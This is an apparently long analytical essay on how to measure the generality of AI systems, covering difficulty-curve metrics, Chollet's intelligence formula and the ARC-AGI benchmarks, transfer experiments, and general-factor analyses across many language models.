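The correlation of 0.92 in object recognition is much less informative than it looks. Participants saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it showed. The analysis had only eight data points: one for the pooled results of 1,472 humans, one for the pooled results of five macaques, and six for individual neural networks. The range of difficulties was also narrow, so a strong performer's curve stayed high and then dropped steeply near the top of the range, which produces high generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up alone might explain the correlation, but in their discussion they attribute it to the pressure of limited resources, a claim that needs better evidence than this.

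In the odour test, rats had to tell a new scent from ones they had already smelled, with up to 72 scents in a session. Researchers often score this test by counting correct answers before the first mistake, as if each rat had a fixed memory capacity. But most of the rats' performance declined only slightly as the number of scents grew, with no sharp drop, which casts doubt on whether they had a fixed capacity.

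### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

The psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he explained the pattern with a general factor, *g*. He also found that the pattern was weaker among more able people, which later researchers called Spearman's law of diminishing returns. According to Hernández-Orallo, the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in Spearman's low-ability group and 0.47 in the normal group. If the law held for AI, more capable systems might rely less on general skills and more on specialised ones.

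Psychologists disagree about why test scores correlate less strongly among more able people. Spearman compared *g* to an economic input with diminishing returns. Detterman and Daniel argued that a deficit in some central mental process limits every other process, which makes all of a person's scores similarly low. Critics suspect that the tests create the effect. Able people may find the questions too easy to need much general intelligence, and their scores often vary less, which leaves less variation for *g* to explain. Hernández-Orallo describes a 1995 experiment in which Fogarty and Stankov gave harder problems to the more able group, whose scores then correlated more strongly than those of the less able group.

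The 2019 paper looked for the law in AI with two studies. One used the results of a 2015 competition in which programs played many different video games. The other placed simple programs in small artificial worlds run by cellular automata (grids whose cells change according to fixed rules). Neither study found the law or clear evidence for the opposite law.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reformulate the law for their new measure. If returns diminish, generality should correlate negatively with capability. Only three of the correlations in the table are negative, and one of those is −0.01. The clearest negative correlation is −0.32, for iris flowers, but it becomes +0.11 with a different measure of difficulty.

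They expect this because easy tasks use fewer resources, so a system with a limited budget can solve more tasks by covering the easy ones first. With a larger budget, it can cover harder tasks without neglecting the easy ones. They also suspect that test design partly explains the traditional law, since psychologists usually remove questions that are too easy or too hard to distinguish between test takers.

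However, Spearman's version of the law is about how strongly tests correlate within a group, while the new version is about whether capable individuals have flatter difficulty curves. A correlation near zero is therefore evidence against the new version but does not refute Spearman's.

### Whose difficulty?

Results on the iris data depend heavily on the measure of difficulty. The task is to identify the species of 150 flowers from the size of their petals and sepals. Under one measure, a flower is difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belong to other species. The other measure is the number of steps a decision tree needs to classify the flower. Changing the measure reverses the sign of the correlation. The most general classifier also changes, from a hybrid of a decision tree and a simple probability model under one measure to a support vector machine under the other.

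Many tasks have no obvious measure of difficulty. Counting the parts of a legal question, for example, doesn't show how hard it is, so testers often estimate difficulty from other test takers' results. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) does this for commonsense questions, using the answers of 12 language models. Its statistical model gives each system its own ability but assumes that success falls equally steeply for all of them as difficulty rises, so it can't detect differences in generality. Estimating difficulty this way also makes the score depend on the population of test takers again. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that adding many copies of one odd specialist could change the difficulties so much that ordinary systems look odd.

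Human difficulty is another possible scale, but it often doesn't match what models find hard. In one set of exam questions in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), 32.2% of the questions in the hardest third for people were solved by more than 90% of the models. Models also fail at tasks most people find easy. In the word puzzles in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), over 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", but models missed them more than 92% of the time. A human scale counts these failures against a model's generality, which is reasonable if the purpose is to warn users, who will expect a system that solves hard puzzles to solve easy ones. But it is the wrong scale for measuring how evenly the system covers what is easy *for it*.

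Models can't reliably supply the difficulty values themselves. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems from 1 to 10. Their ratings identified the hardest problems but were barely related to the models' success on the rest.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also considers defining difficulty by a model's own expected success rate. That definition works for predicting failures, but it would make a generality score circular. If difficulty were 1 minus a system's own success rate, every system with tasks at all difficulty levels would have the curve ψ(h) = 1 − h and a normalised generality of 0.67.

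### General at chess

The chess programs in Reykjavik averaged 0.73 for generality, more than twice the average for people solving mazes. Difficulty was the opponent's final score in the tournament. Zappa, the winner, won every game except a draw with Fute, which finished last and lost all its other games. Programs mostly beat weak opponents and lost to strong ones, so their curves fell steeply. The programs were general at chess, as their high score indicates, but the score doesn't measure whether they can do anything else.

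A broader test helps less than one might hope. Suppose a test has ten domains, with equal numbers of tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10, and each system solves either all or none of the tasks in each domain.

| Domains mastered | Capability (Ψ) | 1/S | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.33 | 0 |

A chess engine that masters one domain gets the same generality scores as a system that masters nine, and the difference in breadth appears only in their capability scores. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure the range of tasks separately from their difficulty, because capability here includes range. Burden and Hernández-Orallo, who applied the curves to AI safety, concede that this approach doesn't capture "systems performing tasks over wildly different areas of problem-space".

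Normalised generality also depends on the range of difficulties in the test. For example, a system might succeed at everything up to difficulty 4 in half the domains and at nothing else, so that Ψ is 2 and S² is 4. If the test stops at difficulty 4, the system's normalised generality is 0. If the test continues to 10, the score rises to 1 − 4/16 = 0.75, although the system hasn't changed and still fails completely in half the domains. A developer could therefore raise a system's score by adding harder tasks that it can't do.

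Most of these problems would be smaller if testers reported a separate curve for each domain and counted how many domains reached a required level. But testers would then have to make the decisions about domains that the measure was meant to avoid. They would also need a difficulty scale that is comparable across domains such as chess and translation. The ADeLe scales, which rate how much of each ability a task demands, are one attempt to provide this.

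### Difficulty curves for language models

Researchers have applied the curves and the underlying definition to language models more readily than the generality score. In *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* (2022), Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues adopt the definition of generality as solving a range of tasks up to some difficulty. They gave questionnaires to two groups of 36 and 34 people and 432 prompts to GPT-3 to compare the cost of doing everyday tasks with and without the model. They used difficulty to interpret failures. A model that fails even the easiest examples may not have understood the request, while one that fails only on harder examples has probably reached the limit of its ability. They concluded that GPT-3 had a limited understanding of commands and was far from general-purpose in ordinary use.

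Dhar and colleagues propose judging language models by the difficulty curve and 1/S, but they report no generality scores. Their formula for the spread also differs from the 2021 version that they cite. It is

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the system's successes. With this formula a perfect cut-off has an S² of Ψ³/12 instead of zero. A system that does everything up to difficulty 5 gets a generality of 0.31, and one that does everything only up to 2 gets 1.22, so the score falls as capability rises. Worse, a specialist that does everything up to 5 in half the domains gets 0.44, which is higher than the score of the system that covers all of them. The 2021 formula ranks these last two correctly, with a generality of 0.4 for the specialist and infinity for the other system.

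Medical tests suggest that strong language models can differ in how their success rates change as questions get harder. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), GPT-5 ranked first overall, and its success rate fell steadily to 65.8% on the hardest questions. Codex-mini, another model near the top, got 88.5% of the easiest questions right and 98.1% of the next easiest before its success rate fell. An average would hide that difference. All the questions were medical, however, so these results don't measure breadth across fields.

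The word-puzzle study suggests a closer link between shape and capability. The steepness of the models' difficulty gradients varied about tenfold, and *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* reports that steepness varied with the same differences in capacity that determined how many words the models found. Steepness is only a rough stand-in for 1/S, but on that test it may have added little information beyond a capability score.

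## Measuring transfer to unfamiliar tasks

Transfer breadth is how far a system's skill extends to tasks unlike those in its training. Task lists and difficulty curves describe what a system can already do, but not how it would handle a task that isn't on the list.

Suppose two systems can each do the same 50 kinds of office task. Developers trained the first on thousands of examples of every kind. They trained the second on only ten of the kinds, but it can learn any of the other 40 from a few examples. Counting tasks gives both systems the same generality score. If a user brings a 51st kind of task, though, the first system will probably fail until developers retrain it, while the second will probably manage after a short demonstration.

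A risk assessor might care more about the second system because regulators assign tiers before they know every use. Testers can cover the first system's trained skills, which account for nearly all the harms it could cause. They can't list all the second system's skills in advance, because a user with a manual and a few examples can teach it a new one after the assessment. But if a system can already cause harm, it doesn't matter how it acquired the skill. A program that only designs pathogens may be unable to transfer that skill to other tasks and still be dangerous, so a transfer score could supplement a capability test but not replace it.

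### Skill that developers can buy

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but a chess program's skill may only show that its programmers were good at learning.

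Chollet distinguishes local, broad and extreme generalisation. A classifier that recognises new photographs of cats after seeing thousands of others generalises locally, while a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen generalises broadly. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and Chollet reserves the word "generality" for the human version of it. He also requires a task to be new to both the system and its developers, because developers who knew the task could solve it themselves and hard-code the answer.

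His definition of intelligence has several parts, most of which nobody can compute.

| Term | Meaning | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Average score on a task | Testers can measure it |
| Scope | The valued tasks that a system can learn to do well enough | Testers can only sample it, and someone must choose the values |
| Priors | The share of a task's solution that the system contains before training | Not computable |
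| Experience | The relevant new information that the system receives while learning | Not computable, but testers can count examples or actions |
| Generalisation difficulty | The share of the solution that neither the priors nor the best training-time solution supplies | Not computable, but testers can check roughly how new a task is |

The obstacle is Kolmogorov complexity, as it was for Legg and Hutter. Chollet writes H(s) for the complexity of s, and H(s | x) for the length of the shortest program that produces s when given x. Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the final test, Train the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, and IS₀ the system before training. Then

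Priors: P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

Experience: E = Σ [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

Generalisation difficulty: GD = H(Sol | Train, IS₀) / H(Sol)

where the sum runs over the steps of training. (Chollet's prose describes GD as the fraction of the solution "explained by" the training-time solution, but the formula gives the fraction left over. The formula fits the rest of the paper, in which a task has zero difficulty if the training-time solution already passes the final test.)

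Intelligence is then the average, over the tasks in the scope, of

ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)

Here ω is the value of the task, θ is the required skill, and the sum covers every course of training C that gets the system to that skill, each weighted by its probability. In the example below, three systems reach the same skill on one task, ω and θ are both 1, and training always succeeds.

| System | P | E | GD | Score |
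|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Well-prepared system | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The slow learner scores lower because it doesn't absorb information the first time, and the formula counts that information again when it appears again. The well-prepared system scores lowest because it started with most of the answer.

Chollet's formula averages how efficiently a system learns across tasks, so learning more tasks doesn't by itself raise the score. A system that learns three tasks very efficiently can score higher than one that learns three thousand slightly less efficiently. Chollet would compare only systems that cover the same scope of tasks. A regulator interested in breadth of transfer would have to report the scope separately.

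Chollet also concedes that it is generally impractical to fully quantify priors, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar ones. This is hard to do for language models. Their initial training on huge amounts of text could count as priors or as experience. The formula penalises it either way, but nobody knows how much of the text is relevant to a given task.

### The ARC tests

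Chollet's practical proposal was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 tasks shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get the answer exactly right.

The design replaces the uncomputable terms with controls. It limits experience to those few demonstrations and assumes only priors that people may be born with, such as the persistence of objects, small numbers and basic geometry. Every task is unique, and 200 are secret, so that solving them requires generalisation. Chollet admitted that the test didn't quantify generalisation difficulty, and that nobody had established whether scores predicted success at anything else.

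The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two more versions.

| Version | What a system has to do | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | About 20% (2020 contest) | 53.5% (2024 contest); over 75% (OpenAI's o3-preview, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with rules that take several steps | 24% (2025 contest); 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) | 91.25% (2026 contest) |
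| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Work out how to win an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.1% to 0.5% (four leading models) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026); 70.3% or 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

The contest scores up to 2025 and the launch scores for the third version come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The o3-preview figure is from The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, and the Opus 4.5 figure is from ARC Prize. Faisal (2026) reported the latest results in *ARC Prize 2026*. The paired scores for the two Astra models come from different test setups.

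ARC-AGI-3 is the least like an ordinary exam. The system sees a 64-by-64 grid and chooses one action per turn, such as a key press or a click, without being told the rules or the goal. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The score for each completed level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the system's number, squared, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Later levels count more, and caps stop unusually quick wins from inflating the total.

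Testers stop a system once it has taken five times as many actions as a human. A system that finished every level of every game, however inefficiently, would therefore score at least about 4%. The launch scores were far below that, so the models must have left most levels unfinished. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models.

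The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. The human baseline comes from the middle of the group that finished a level and leaves out those who gave up, so scoring 100% is harder than matching a typical participant.

### Transfer or targeted effort?

The rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months overstates how much the range of new tasks that AI systems can handle has grown, because part of it comes from how the foundation designs its tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the previous contest, describes every version as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The designers look for tasks that current systems fail, so a new version starts near zero even if those systems transfer well to many other tasks.

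Developers may also have optimised their systems for the tests. The Decoder describes laboratories tuning their systems to ARC's logic. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC data. Developers could have included that data by accident, since ARC puzzles are all over the web.

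A developer can also train a model for these puzzles without copying old ones. The developer has a model invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, checks the answers automatically, and trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of repetitions, the invented puzzles cover the space of possible puzzles so densely that the secret test puzzles are no longer unfamiliar.

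Very narrow systems can also do fairly well on ARC. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch for an hour and a half on only ARC puzzles. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that another small model, with 76 million parameters, reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026. These systems have learned to infer new grid rules from a few examples, but they can't translate a sentence. An ARC score can therefore measure transfer within a family of puzzles without showing how broadly a system can transfer what it has learned.

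The gap between test setups instead comes from how the model retains information. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that its standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" setup uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's standard score varied from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort the testers selected. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

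The model was the same in both setups, so extra training on ARC can't explain the difference. The standard setup seems to test note-taking as well as learning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup.

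Memory features are useful for any long task, but software written around particular games can help greatly with one game and not at all with another. In a test in early 2026, the foundation hired researchers to build general-purpose software around existing models, using three public games as examples, and then tried the software on games the researchers hadn't seen. Software from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

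For a risk tier, the adapter result is usually more relevant, because people use models with their memory features on. But the choice of setup could change which models cross a threshold. Faisal gives standard scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. Only Claude would cross a 75% threshold on these scores. With adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 97.5%, so both would cross it.

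The 100% score is still informative. The foundation designed the private games to be unlike the public ones. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which is hard to explain as blind trial and error. It also kept compact notes on each game's rules in its own shorthand. These results are good evidence that leading models can learn unfamiliar games from little experience, although training on similar games may have helped.

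It is less clear how much further the ability extends. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and points out that its games are predictable and have fixed goals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the possibility that the tests measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model a genuine advance but expects it to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports the perfect score but also notes that users were complaining of failures.

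Faisal writes that the organisers see the same abilities behind AI's recent proofs on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. These results are remarkable, but they come from mathematics, where a computer can check every step. To show that ARC scores predict success elsewhere, researchers would need scores for many systems on both ARC and a range of unrelated tasks.

### Training in one domain and testing in another

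Training experiments address transfer more directly. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models succeed in a domain only if they already know enough about it and training can give them exact feedback on their answers. If so, training a model on mathematics should do little to improve its performance in a subject it barely knows.

Some gains from training on one task carry over to others. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by having it play a simplified form of poker against itself. Its results improved by 8.6% in mathematics and 8.4% in general reasoning, even though the training contained no mathematics problems. These gains were larger than those from training it to imitate 25,000 expert games.

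Transfer depends on the training method as well as the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other fields. They then trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Versions trained by reinforcement (trying answers and receiving rewards for correct ones) generalised well to other domains, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. Two models with equal mathematics scores can therefore differ considerably in how well their gains transfer.

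Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six domains, using 92,000 problems, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*. The model improved readily at mathematics, code and science when trained on other domains, but it needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. Mathematics, code and science are common in the text that models first learn from, so training on other domains may have brought out skills the model already had. This explanation fits the foundation's argument. It also makes "unfamiliar" harder to define, because a domain can be absent from the last stage of training but common in the first. All three experiments used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so the size of the effects may have changed.

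### A procedure for assessors

These experiments suggest holding out whole domains, measuring how much a system gains from each unit of new experience, and checking for contamination, where test material or something very like it has leaked into training.

Testing a system on new questions from a familiar domain measures only local generalisation, so the assessor has to test it on a domain that was kept out of its training. Chollet suggests training a system on one game and measuring how much practice it needs to learn related games that its developers don't know about. For example, a system trained on the battle game Dota 2 might have to learn League of Legends.

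This works for a laboratory that controls the training. An outside regulator rarely knows what a commercial model was trained on and may have to invent new domains. ARC-AGI-3 uses programs that solve its invented games to check that the games differ. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too alike. For example, if the separate solutions are 400 lines each, the games fail the check when a joint program needs 400 lines or fewer.

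Invented domains may be so artificial that success in them is weak evidence of ability in chemistry or fraud. Testing only a few of them also gives unstable results, as the Duke software's scores of 97.1% and 0% illustrate.

Gain per unit of experience is harder to interpret than it sounds. Suppose two models learn a new domain from worked examples.

| Examples seen | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
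| 0 | 20% | 70% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% |
| 20 | 80% | 85% |

Over the first ten examples, A gains four percentage points per example and B gains one, but B reaches 80% after ten examples and A only after twenty. Chollet advises fixing a level of skill and comparing how much experience each system needs to reach it, which favours B. Yet B may simply have started with more relevant knowledge, and it has less room to improve. An assessor should publish the whole curve, including the starting score, because a user who wants to misuse the model cares when it reaches 80%, while someone predicting its behaviour in a truly new domain needs the slope.

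The unit of experience also affects the comparison. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on GPT-6 Astra's best standard run, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, while human participants received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. With the adapter, the model learned from fewer actions than people did, but it was not cheaper in either setup.

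To check for contamination, an assessor can look for knowledge the prompt didn't supply, as with Gemini's colours. The assessor can also change a task's surface, for instance by swapping its symbols, and see whether the score falls. *PotARCin* (2026) similarly examines whether a model that has inferred a rule in an ARC-AGI-1 task can reuse it in closely related ones. A model that solves the original task but can't apply its rule to the related ones has probably learned less than its score implies.

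A clean result doesn't rule out contamination. A model trained on millions of synthetic lookalikes may handle altered versions of the questions well, and its training data will contain no copied questions to find. The questions also become less secret with use, because testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer's servers. The foundation therefore keeps a second set of 55 games for its contest and shows it to very few partners. It is already working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027.

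## The general factor across many models

Difficulty curves and transfer tests examine one system at a time. Researchers can also give the same tests to hundreds of models and see whether the scores rise and fall together. If models that do well at law also do well at coding and chemistry, a score in one field is a good guide to the others, and a separate score for breadth may be redundant.

Spearman proposed *g* to explain a pattern now called the positive manifold, in which every pair of tests in a set correlates positively across test takers. Among people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor explains 40% to 50% of the variation in scores, according to Ilić and Gignac (2024) in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Language models' scores usually correlate more strongly, and researchers disagree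 about why.

### Extracting the factor

Principal component analysis is a common way to extract a general factor. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The analyst rescales every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test dominates just because its scores are more spread out, and then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. If all its weights have the same sign, it is a candidate for a general factor, and each model's value on it is that model's general score.

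The main readout is the variance ratio, the share of all variation that the first component explains. With K tests, each with a variance of 1, the total is K, so

variance ratio = λ₁ / K

where λ₁, the variance of the first component, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, then λ₁ = 1 + (K − 1)r. Ten tests with correlations of 0.5 therefore give an eigenvalue of 5.5 and a variance ratio of 55%.

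Chance alone can produce a high ratio when there are few models. To check for this, analysts shuffle each column, which breaks any link between the tests, and see whether the real eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. A cruder rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1.

Factor analysis, a related method, splits each score into a part that depends on shared factors and a part specific to the test. A test's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. In the example with ten tests, each loading is √0.5, or about 0.71, and the factor explains 50% of the variation, compared with 55% for the first principal component. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *IQ Test for LLMs* that a quirk of a single test can dominate a principal component, whereas factor analysis treats it as noise. Percentages from the two methods are therefore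 not strictly comparable. Some studies also report the share of only the shared variation, which makes the number larger.

### A perfect factor from lopsided models

A general factor describes a group of models, and it can be strong even if no model in the group is general. The table shows two invented groups of three models, each with scores on three tests.

| Group | First model | Second model | Third model | Correlation between any two tests |
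|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 1, 1, 5 | 2, 2, 6 | 3, 3, 7 | 1 |
| Even | 50, 51, 49 | 51, 49, 50 | 49, 50, 51 | −0.5 |

The lopsided group has a perfect general factor, with a variance ratio of 100%, although every model does far better on the third test than on the other two. The models in the even group have almost identical scores on all three tests, but the correlations are negative and there is no general factor. (The first component still explains 50% of the variation in the even group, so it is important to check the signs of the weights as well as the ratio.)

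Correlations compare models with one another and ignore each test's average, so a weakness that all the models share doesn't weaken the general factor. For example, *A Definition of AGI* gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for memory storage, a gap that correlations between tests can't reveal. A model's general score indicates its capability compared with other models. It doesn't measure the model's breadth, which the single-system metric 1/S tries to measure.

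The factor still matters for measuring breadth. With a pass mark of 3 on every test, the models in the lopsided group pass one, one and three tests. If a single factor explains everything, a model with a higher general score always passes at least as many tests as one with a lower score, wherever the pass marks are. Counting passed tests would then add no information beyond the general score. The weaker the factor, the more breadth can vary separately from that score.

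### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

Three early studies looked for a general factor in language models. Ilić (2023) published *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* and then worked with Gignac on the 2024 paper. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reported a more complicated result in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*.

| Study | Models | Tests | Mean correlation | Result |
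|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 0.84 | One factor, with 85% of the variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | A general factor, with 66%, and a smaller one for knowledge and reading |
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning |

Ilić's factor was very stable. He repeatedly drew two sets of ten tests with none in common, and the general scores from the two sets had an average correlation of 0.99. In a separate group of 88 models on ten other tests, the factor also explained 85% of the variance. But he had started with 60 tests and dropped those on which too many models scored close to chance. Guessing adds noise, which lowers correlations, so the 85% applies only to tests that most of these models could partly do.

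Many entries on the public leaderboard that Ilić used were near-copies of each other. To address this, Ilić and Gignac cut a later sample from 3,862 models to 591. Two less strict selections, with 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results, so near-copies were probably not the main cause of the general factor.

The choice of tests is a bigger concern. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from the same 57-subject exam that Hendrycks and colleagues gave to GPT-3, and none covered spatial ability, memory span or processing speed. Ilić and Gignac concede that this may have inflated the factor, but they point out that the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, which is lower than 0.73.

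Their data also fitted theories of human ability poorly. They had expected four separate abilities beneath the general factor, but the four-ability model failed and they settled for one. Scores on two sets of elementary mathematics questions correlated at only 0.35, while scores on European history and on a mixture of law, ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.94. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or merely achievement (knowledge and skills that the models absorbed in training).

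The three factors that Burnell, Hao and colleagues found do not rule out a general factor, because they are correlated. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 with language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text) and at 0.51 with reasoning. When factors correlate, an analyst can usually extract a more general factor from them, as psychologists do when they place *g* above narrower human abilities. The study included only 29 models, too few to determine how many factors there were.

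### Newer models and harder tests

All these models are now far behind the best systems, but a strong first factor also appears in later data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The paper takes this as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing and that evaluators need tests of more basic abilities.

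The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one coding test is therefore only slightly more informative about its rank on another coding test than about its rank on a test in another field. By the formula for correlated tasks given earlier, 17 tests with correlations of 0.73 carry about as much information as 1.3 independent ones.

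Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its article *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the underlying data. The first component explained about half the variation, with positive weights for benchmarks as different as graduate science and programming. Many models hadn't taken every test, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from models with similar results. The exact share of variation explained depends partly on those estimates.

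A much smaller second component was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models still did better in software engineering than their general scores predicted, but that the two most recent Claude models it examined were within one point of their general score in mathematics.

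Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, ethical judgement and graduate-level reasoning. This looks like strong evidence against a general factor. Tasks that seemed similar often ended up on different factors. For example, two question-answering tests separated because one depended on physics derivations and the other on finding evidence in a text.

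But Maimon and colleagues required the factors to be uncorrelated and then rotated them so that each task depended on as few factors as possible. Ilić had avoided this kind of rotation because it makes a general factor mathematically impossible to extract. The eight factors may usefully describe models' skills, but they are weak evidence for or against a general factor. The published version of the paper, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2026), emphasises how much the 44 tasks overlap.

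The most extreme result comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) analysed 29 models' answers to 428 of the questions. Using an index called hierarchical omega, they attribute 99.8% of the common variation to a single factor.

That figure is nearly meaningless here. The formula compares the general factor only with noise in individual questions and has no term for abilities in particular subjects. With 428 questions, the noise mostly averages out, so the formula would give about 98% even if the general factor explained only 9% of the variation in each question.

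Sharma and colleagues' other evidence is better. A question's subject explained only 3.5% of the variation in which models got it right, and ability estimates from four individual subjects had correlations of 0.81 to 0.87 with overall ability. The lowest correlation, for mathematics, still leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, although some of that is noise. Sharma and colleagues also had to exclude eight models with too many missing answers. These were disproportionately reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Other research links such models to a weakening of the general factor.

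### Did the factor weaken?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracks the general factor over time. Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though more than half the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had results on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variation on these five, and the second about 7%.

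He then dropped the science benchmark and divided the models into four periods. The last column of the table corrects an apparent error in the paper's eigenvalues.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component | Second eigenvalue (printed) | Second eigenvalue (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
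| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

Krakauer argues that the factor was strongest when every laboratory was building larger versions of the same design. It fell from 92% to 64% as reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 arrived and laboratories began to specialise. He suggests that a second dimension was emerging, which separates models that search deeply for an answer from those that recall a lot.

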